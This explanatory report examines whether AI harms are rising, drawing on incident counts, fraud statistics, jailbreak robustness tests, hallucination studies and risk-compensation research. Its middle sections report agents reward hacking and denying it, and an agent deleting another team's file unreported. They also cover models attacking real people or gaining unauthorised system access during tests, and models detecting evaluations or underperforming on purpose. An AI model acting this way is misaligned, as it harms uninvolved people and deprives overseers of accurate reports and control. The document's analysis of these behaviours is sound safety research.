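MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a separate project, tries to add information that a count of incidents lacks. It uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each case, including by how serious the harm was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested whether models classify cases as well as experts do.

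Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident by severity, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower subtype. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The team compared eight models' answers with those labels, using the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the standard to beat.

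Several models met that standard on severity, cause and broad type without any help. The eight models did worst on the EU risk level, where four agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 met or beat the standard on all five.

The standard was low, though. The reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and by convention that counts as only "fair". The models also had a slightly easier task, since discussion had presumably removed some of each reviewer's quirks from the labels. And the team developed the clearer instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so it plans to hold some cases back in a larger study.

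Based on the pilot, a model could plausibly sort thousands of reports about as consistently as people do. But a chart of severity over time would still be unreliable, because careful readers of the same report often disagree about how bad the harm was, and a classifier can't grade cases that are missing from the database.

### Harm figures from outside AI news

Fraud statistics avoid some of these problems. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims whether or not the press covers their cases, and it records the money lost. Losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before, according to PPC Land. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597.

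For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. This was the first such breakdown in the report's 25 years, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. The figures could also be too high, because the category consists of complaints that "contained references" to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. A victim of a fake "AI trading platform" would presumably mention AI even if the scammer used none, which might matter because investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. The category also includes voice clones, forged identity documents and fake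 videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Most of those come from other kinds of AI, and language models' share of the total is unknown.

Total losses reported to the FBI grew by about $4.3 billion, or 26%, in 2025. Even if AI-related losses had been zero the year before, the $893 million reported in 2025 would account for only about a fifth of that increase. The rest came from complaints that didn't mention AI. Language models may have helped with some of those crimes, but attributing the whole increase to AI is a guess.

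The Consumer Federation of America gives a much larger estimate of the cost of AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation started from the FBI's data and scaled total losses up about sevenfold to allow for crimes that victims don't report. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million by the same factor gives $6.3 billion, so the estimate appears to be the FBI's figure adjusted for unreported crimes rather than independent evidence.

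Data breaches are even harder to attribute to AI. The telecoms company Verizon recorded 927 breaches at financial and insurance firms in the year to October 2024 and 1,300 in the following year. Mengesha and colleagues examined these figures but found no source that recorded how many breaches involved AI, and they labelled the trend in AI-enabled breaches unclassifiable.

In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Unlike the news counts, the survey shows what share of organisations had incidents. But it covers every kind of AI, and it relies on managers to notice incidents and admit to them. The results suggest that incidents became more frequent at the organisations that already had them, but these may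 simply be the organisations that used AI most.

### What a usable measure would need

A usable measure first needs a fixed definition. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Neither news collection is this consistent. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases, while the AI Incident Database keeps revising its totals for past years.

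Interpreting incident counts also requires a measure of exposure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, and colleagues tried to build one for the whole field. They averaged database entries, lawsuits and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index, which rose nearly fourfold from 2023 to 2025. Their usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Incidents per unit of use still fell when they dropped any single data source.

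Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what counts as use. Part of the usage index is companies' spending on AI models, which grew 25-fold, and a dollar spent is not an opportunity for harm in the way that a conversation is. The incident data also include banned accounts, and some of those bans prevented harm. Trout and colleagues' closest like-for-like comparison is between OpenAI's content-moderation figures, which grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, and the number of ChatGPT messages, which grew 5.8-fold. That is a fall of only about 12% per message, and even that is hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them.

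Narrower questions get better answers. Mengesha and colleagues worked through two, one about crashes of self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it:

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | about 57 million | about 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
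| All chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Share that were harmful | about 60% | about 33% |

In both cases the failure rate fell by nearly half while total harm rose. The crash figures are more reliable than the chatbot figures because US regulators require companies to report crashes that meet set criteria, although the mileage is partly extrapolated. For the chatbot figures, Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's own statements about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and extended them to every other chatbot. Accounting for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while exposure grew, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases the trend was too unclear to classify.

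Matching entries on chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two to twelve, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7.

Neither example measures severity. A death and a damaged bumper each add one to the crash count, and the chatbot count leaves out what the person did after the conversation. For fraud, dollars lost are a good measure of severity, but frequency is hard to measure because scammers don't disclose how often they use a model and hardly anyone reports a failed attempt.

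## Do models become safer as they become more capable?

The main problem with incident counts is that they depend on how many people use a model and how closely the press is watching. Safety tests avoid this by giving every model the same tasks and measuring how often each one fails. But tests differ from real use, and newer models are getting better at telling the two apart.

The best closed models have become much harder to misuse in some areas since 2024, and some newer agents break fewer rules than earlier ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from developers' deliberate work, not from capability itself, so it varies widely between companies and between kinds of harm.

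### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading models by late 2025. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and over 7 hours to defeat the later model's. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

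The comparison probably overstates the change. The expert got past the earlier model's safeguards with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. The later model required a new jailbreak. If the expert had published it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. The strength of a developer's safeguards therefore depends partly on how quickly it fixes published jailbreaks. AISI attributes the progress partly to faster fixes, along with better safety training and extra programs that monitor conversations as they happen.

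Two models are also too few to establish a trend. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not necessarily create risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. But the answers have been getting more useful, so people who break a model's safeguards have more to gain, even though the safeguards have become harder to break. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

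In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, the chance is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% and 5.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 24 attempts at 2.9%, or 11 at 6.2%. But real attempts are not independent. A model that has resisted ten similar requests will probably resist the eleventh, so an attacker may need many more.

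Even as safeguards get stronger, the cost of getting around them may be falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence of this. Their evidence is compatible with AISI's result if developers' costs have risen even faster than the time an attacker needs.

### Why the protection is uneven

AISI's seven-hour figure is for a well-defended model in one of the best-defended categories of misuse. AISI found that some very recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks available to almost anyone, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes most of the difference to how much work each company put into its defences and which of its models it chose to protect best.

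A single model's safeguards can also be stronger on some subjects than on others. AISI usually found models much harder to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason is that a developer may build a monitoring program for only one category of misuse. Another is that some subjects have few innocent uses. A filter can block detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without annoying many customers, but blocking every persuasive email would make the product useless to marketers.

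The 40-fold increase is relevant to forecasts of the worst possible harm, because biological weapons are among the most serious forms of misuse. It provides very little evidence about total harm from misuse, since fraud and extortion are far more common and developers have defended against them much less well. Progress has been smaller still for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

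### Capability is a poor guide to robustness

Models' capability is only weakly related to their resistance to attacks in AISI's data, although a more capable model might be expected to see through a disguised request and refuse it. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is consistent with a small benefit from capability but not a dependable one.

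AISI concludes that the effort and resources developers put into their defences matter most. The weak correlation doesn't establish this on its own, because AISI did not plot effort against robustness. The variation within single models is better evidence. A model has the same general ability whether someone asks it about viruses or fraud, so its ability can't explain why its defences are much stronger on viruses.

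Greater capability can make a model easier to attack. If a developer improves the model but keeps an older, weaker program to monitor it, the model may understand requests that the monitor doesn't. Newer releases are also not always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1, the newest of three Anthropic models, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8.

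If robustness came automatically with capability, optimists could expect misuse to get harder for as long as AI kept improving. Because it depends on effort, they also have to assume that developers will keep paying for it, including new companies with less money and less to lose. There are some signs of this. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks set out the tests and protections that a company intends to use, so they are evidence of plans more than of results. (Factual errors are a different matter, since a model that knows more has a direct advantage in getting facts right.)

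### Do newer agents break fewer rules?

Agents can cause harm without any attacker, so Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The table shows the average share of runs in which each of a selection of these models cheated.

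| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank models that are a few points apart. It can distinguish 4% from 50%, though, and the fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is probably real. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is the company's cheaper line, so this isn't quite a comparison of one generation with the next.

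All these models were current or recent in late 2026, and the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Whether AI is getting safer therefore depends on which company's agent you consider. The order also changes from test to test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the most resistant when outsiders tried to hijack an agent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

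When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating made them look more capable than they were.

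Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, a few sentences that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them. Cybersecurity tasks may produce unusually high rates because the assignment is to break into something, which makes it harder than in office work to distinguish a clever solution from a forbidden one.

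Some tests of language models have affected people who were not involved in them. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it targeted a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

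The overall rate of serious misconduct is hard to state because it depends so much on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through records of about 481 million runs, which found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as serious. That is one in 120 million, but the search deliberately took in a huge range of records, including many from runs that gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. Neither figure measures how often a model breaks in when it has both the means and a reason to.

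A model that misbehaves less often can also do more damage each time. An agent that breaks rules a tenth as often as its predecessor is safer only if each violation does less than ten times the damage. AISI tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Success rates rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025, although the tasks were simplified and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

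### When the model suspects a test

All these results are informative about safety only if a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise a test. A model that does so may give the answers its testers expect, so good results may not show how it behaves outside tests.

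A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often its newer Mythos 5.2 model acted on it, by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. An AI judge linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. The model might have behaved better or worse than usual, or made a different choice that was equally safe.

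A model that rarely breaks the rules in tests may break them much more often when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and breaks the rules in 3% of all runs. If suspicion has no effect, it breaks them 3% of the time in real use too. If it never breaks them when suspicious, all the violations come from the other 5% of runs, where the rate is 60%. A tester who knows only the overall rate can't tell which case applies.

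Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar situations, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Settling the disagreement would require measuring how a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested, and cheema wants Anthropic to publish that measurement.

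A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its reasoning looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as evidence of a real fault even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. The advice is sensible because a model that is willing to attack people it believes are simulated is dangerous if it judges carelessly whether they are real.

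The direct remedy would be to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this gets harder as suspicion becomes more common. If a model suspected a test 95% of the time, it would show no suspicion in only about two of 43 runs, the number AISI used in July. Testers would then need more realistic tests or evidence from ordinary use. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use.

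Models might also hide what they can do. AISI found that some could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted. Its detection methods were less accurate when a larger model did a more complex task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening.

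### Can AI do the safety work?

If robustness depends on effort, it matters a lot whether AI can supply some of that effort. AI already does some of the searching for problems. OpenAI uses agents to look for misbehaviour in its models, according to AIAIAI.FYI. When Anthropic searched 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review them.

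This is a strong result for faults already defined well enough to measure. An agent can try a method, check the score and try something else many more times than a person would have the patience for. But small models may not respond to a fix in the same way as the largest ones. Rewarding an agent for lowering a score also creates the conditions in which agents cheat. If the agent finds a method that makes deception harder to detect, a poor measure will show less deception.

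Searching for a known kind of fault is probably easier to automate than deciding which faults to search for. Anthropic's scan looked for signs of internet access because the company already knew what kind of incident worried it. Designing a better safeguard or choosing which proposal to fund takes a different sort of judgement, so a model's success at sorting records is little evidence that it can do either.

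## Do fewer model errors mean fewer errors in the world?

Better models get more facts right, but a false statement does harm only if someone relies on it, so the harm also depends on how carefully people check. If people check less because a model is usually right, they can miss as many errors as before, or more, even when the model makes far fewer.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Invented citations in court filings seem to have become rarer during 2026, though the count is incomplete. Invented references in scientific papers were still increasing in August 2025, the last month covered by a very large study.

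### Why models guess

A language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by predicting likely text. This works well for facts that appear many times in its training data, but badly for details like the volume and page number of an obscure court ruling, where a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one. A false statement that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a model can't distinguish facts from incorrect statements, ordinary statistical pressure will make it produce some incorrect statements.

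Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that. They typically give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), and guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because those benchmarks dominate the leaderboards on which developers compete.

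### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis already penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which varies widely between leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

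These are not overall error rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out every question the model got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, and a partial answer or none the rest of the time. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest on the test, at 8%.

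The models rank differently when the rate is converted into wrong answers per 100 questions. The 2025 figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones).

| Model | Right answers per 100 | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
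| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | about 57% | 12 |

Fable 5.2 is much more likely than Haiku was to guess when it doesn't have the answer, but it gives about half as many wrong answers because it can answer many more questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models when the test came out, so a year of progress cut the most accurate model's wrong answers by at least two thirds. The real improvement may be larger, since Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

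Much of this gain came from answering more questions correctly, and less of it from saying "I don't know" more often. That matters because "I don't know" shows users what they need to look up, while a wrong answer gives them no warning.

### Search and citation checks

Developers can also let a model search for documents and base its answer on what it finds, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that legal research tools with search still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Students with a search-based tool, Vincent AI, produced hallucinations about as often as those with no AI. Those with OpenAI's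 o1-preview, a reasoning model without search, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

A separate check can catch invented citations after a model produces them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Agreement suggests that a citation is real because several models are unlikely to invent the same false one.

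Checking software is weaker when the source exists but the model misstates its contents. The best checking agent in *Legal Hallucination*, a study from Princeton, reliably spotted cases that didn't exist and citations that led to a different case. It was much less reliable with misquotations, wrong page references and misleading summaries. Software is therefore likely to remove the most obvious errors first and leave those a busy reader is also most likely to miss.

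### Invented cases in court

Court filings are a good place to see which errors get past people, because citations are easy to look up and opposing lawyers have a reason to check them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that discuss AI-hallucinated material in a party's filing. Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that it had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

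The fall may be partly an illusion, because cases reach the database late. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database and are grouped by decision date, Charlotin has since added about 230 older cases, an increase of a third. A similar increase would raise the count for the third quarter of 2026 to about 500 and eliminate the decline.

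Cases involving American lawyers have risen each year. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12. People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, more than lawyers do.

Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, and one estimate of how many court cases they affect supports him. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the documented American cases with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, which gives a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, notes that this includes only the hallucinations that somebody caught. The rate also can't show how often using AI leads to a hallucination, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI.

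Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the recent decline. That is plausible, although *Legal Hallucination* found no consistent fall in invented legal citations across eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. The errors may also have changed in kind. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support a claim. A shift towards errors that are harder to detect would lower Charlotin's count even if just as many errors reached the courts.

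### A law firm with every precaution

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court concerning the insolvency of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

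On April 18 Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Dietderich attached a list of the errors. The firm also reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

The firm already had AI policies and compulsory training, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that its standard review process missed the errors. All three safeguards failed, and the errors were found by opposing lawyers, whose client stood to gain from a mistake. Few other documents are read by someone with such a strong reason to find mistakes, and nobody was looking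 for them in the advice on table salt.

In a Delaware case from November 2026, a correction also failed. A court told a lawyer that quotations in his brief were not real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the law in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

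### Have penalties and rules worked?

Courts have responded with fines, suspensions and new rules. In Vaquill AI's count, the median payment in American cases involving a lawyer was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. A New York federal judge ended one case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

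These measures haven't stopped the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that it has persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Some people have ignored even a direct warning. An Alabama lawyer promised a court not to repeat the mistake, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

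Penalties may still have contributed to the apparent decline, since they became common as the tools improved. A better test would be whether lawyers' cases fall faster than those of people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and no employer to train them.

### Invented references in science

Invented references in scientific papers can be counted without relying on complaints. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some references had always been unmatchable because of misprints or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the level before language models became popular. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

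By August 2025, 0.27% of references in a sample of published biomedical articles were invented, as were 1.91% of those in SSRN, a collection of working papers in social science and law. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest this delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. If so, better tools produced more invented references in total because more people trusted the tools to find sources.

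Existing checks missed most of the invented references. About 79% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. When biology preprints containing invented references were later published in journals, 85% of those references remained after editing and peer review. The study's data predate the apparent decline in court cases, so references may have improved since.

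### Peltzman's cars

Economists have argued for fifty years over risk compensation, the idea that people take less care when technology makes them safer. Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, American regulators began to require equipment such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many died with them. He concluded that the equipment saved some occupants, but that better-protected drivers drove more dangerously, causing more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

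Critics objected that the result depended on the prediction. Leon Robertson criticized Peltzman's statistical model in 1977, and in 1981 compared cars built before and after the rules. He found that the rules had saved many lives, with no sign of extra pedestrian deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and found fewer deaths and no significant evidence of riskier driving. These studies are evidence against Peltzman's claim that compensation cancels the whole benefit, but a partial offset is much harder to rule out.

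Risk compensation could be stronger with AI than with cars. A reckless driver may die, whereas an employee who skips a check often harms someone else. Drivers also have reasons to be careful besides avoiding crashes, but people check a draft only to find errors, so it makes sense to check less when there are fewer of them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less. In his model, a worker keeps checking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. The share of drafts that go out with an error is then

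average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one found)

Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but missing it wastes 600 minutes later. Checking a draft is then worth the time until the chance that an error remains falls to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. This threshold doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. Once the model errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, however, checking is no longer worth the time, and any further drop in the model's error rate equally reduces the share of drafts that reach readers with errors.

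### Do people check less when AI is more reliable?

Recent experiments show that people rely on AI too much, but they mostly compare kinds of help rather than models of differing reliability. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. When they saw only the evidence it had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI's judgement was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. When they also saw its judgement, they followed it too often, and their losses on the items it got wrong cancelled their gains on the items it got right.

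*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not raise it significantly where the model was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people missed more errors when the supporting information came with a recommended verdict. Even with a fact-checking tool available, some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) accepted answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had just told them, although 87% of participants used the tool at least once.

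Lijo tested the effect of reliability directly, but on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up any figure in the original company filings. Lijo told the model to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. On those terms, checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

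When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews at 2% and checked everything at 10% or above. Lijo then gave it drafts of which 30% contained an error but told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it checked every time and no wrong figures got through. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

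This is good evidence that a reputation for reliability can reduce checking, at least for a model that was told what checking costs. People might adjust their checking less precisely, because they rarely know a model's error rate and their habits may lag behind its improvement, which would keep them checking for longer than necessary.

### When fewer errors still means more harm

How far checking has to fall before it cancels an improvement is simple to calculate. Uncaught errors equal the model's error rate times the share of errors that users miss. Suppose that a model's errors fall from 10% of outputs to 2%:

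| Outputs with an error | Share of errors that users catch | Outputs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 0.8% | none | 0.8% |

If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and users keep catching 90% of errors, the rate of uncaught errors also falls fivefold, from 1.0% to 0.2%. If users catch only 40% of the improved model's errors, the uncaught rate rises to 1.2%. They would have to catch 50% to keep it at 1.0%.

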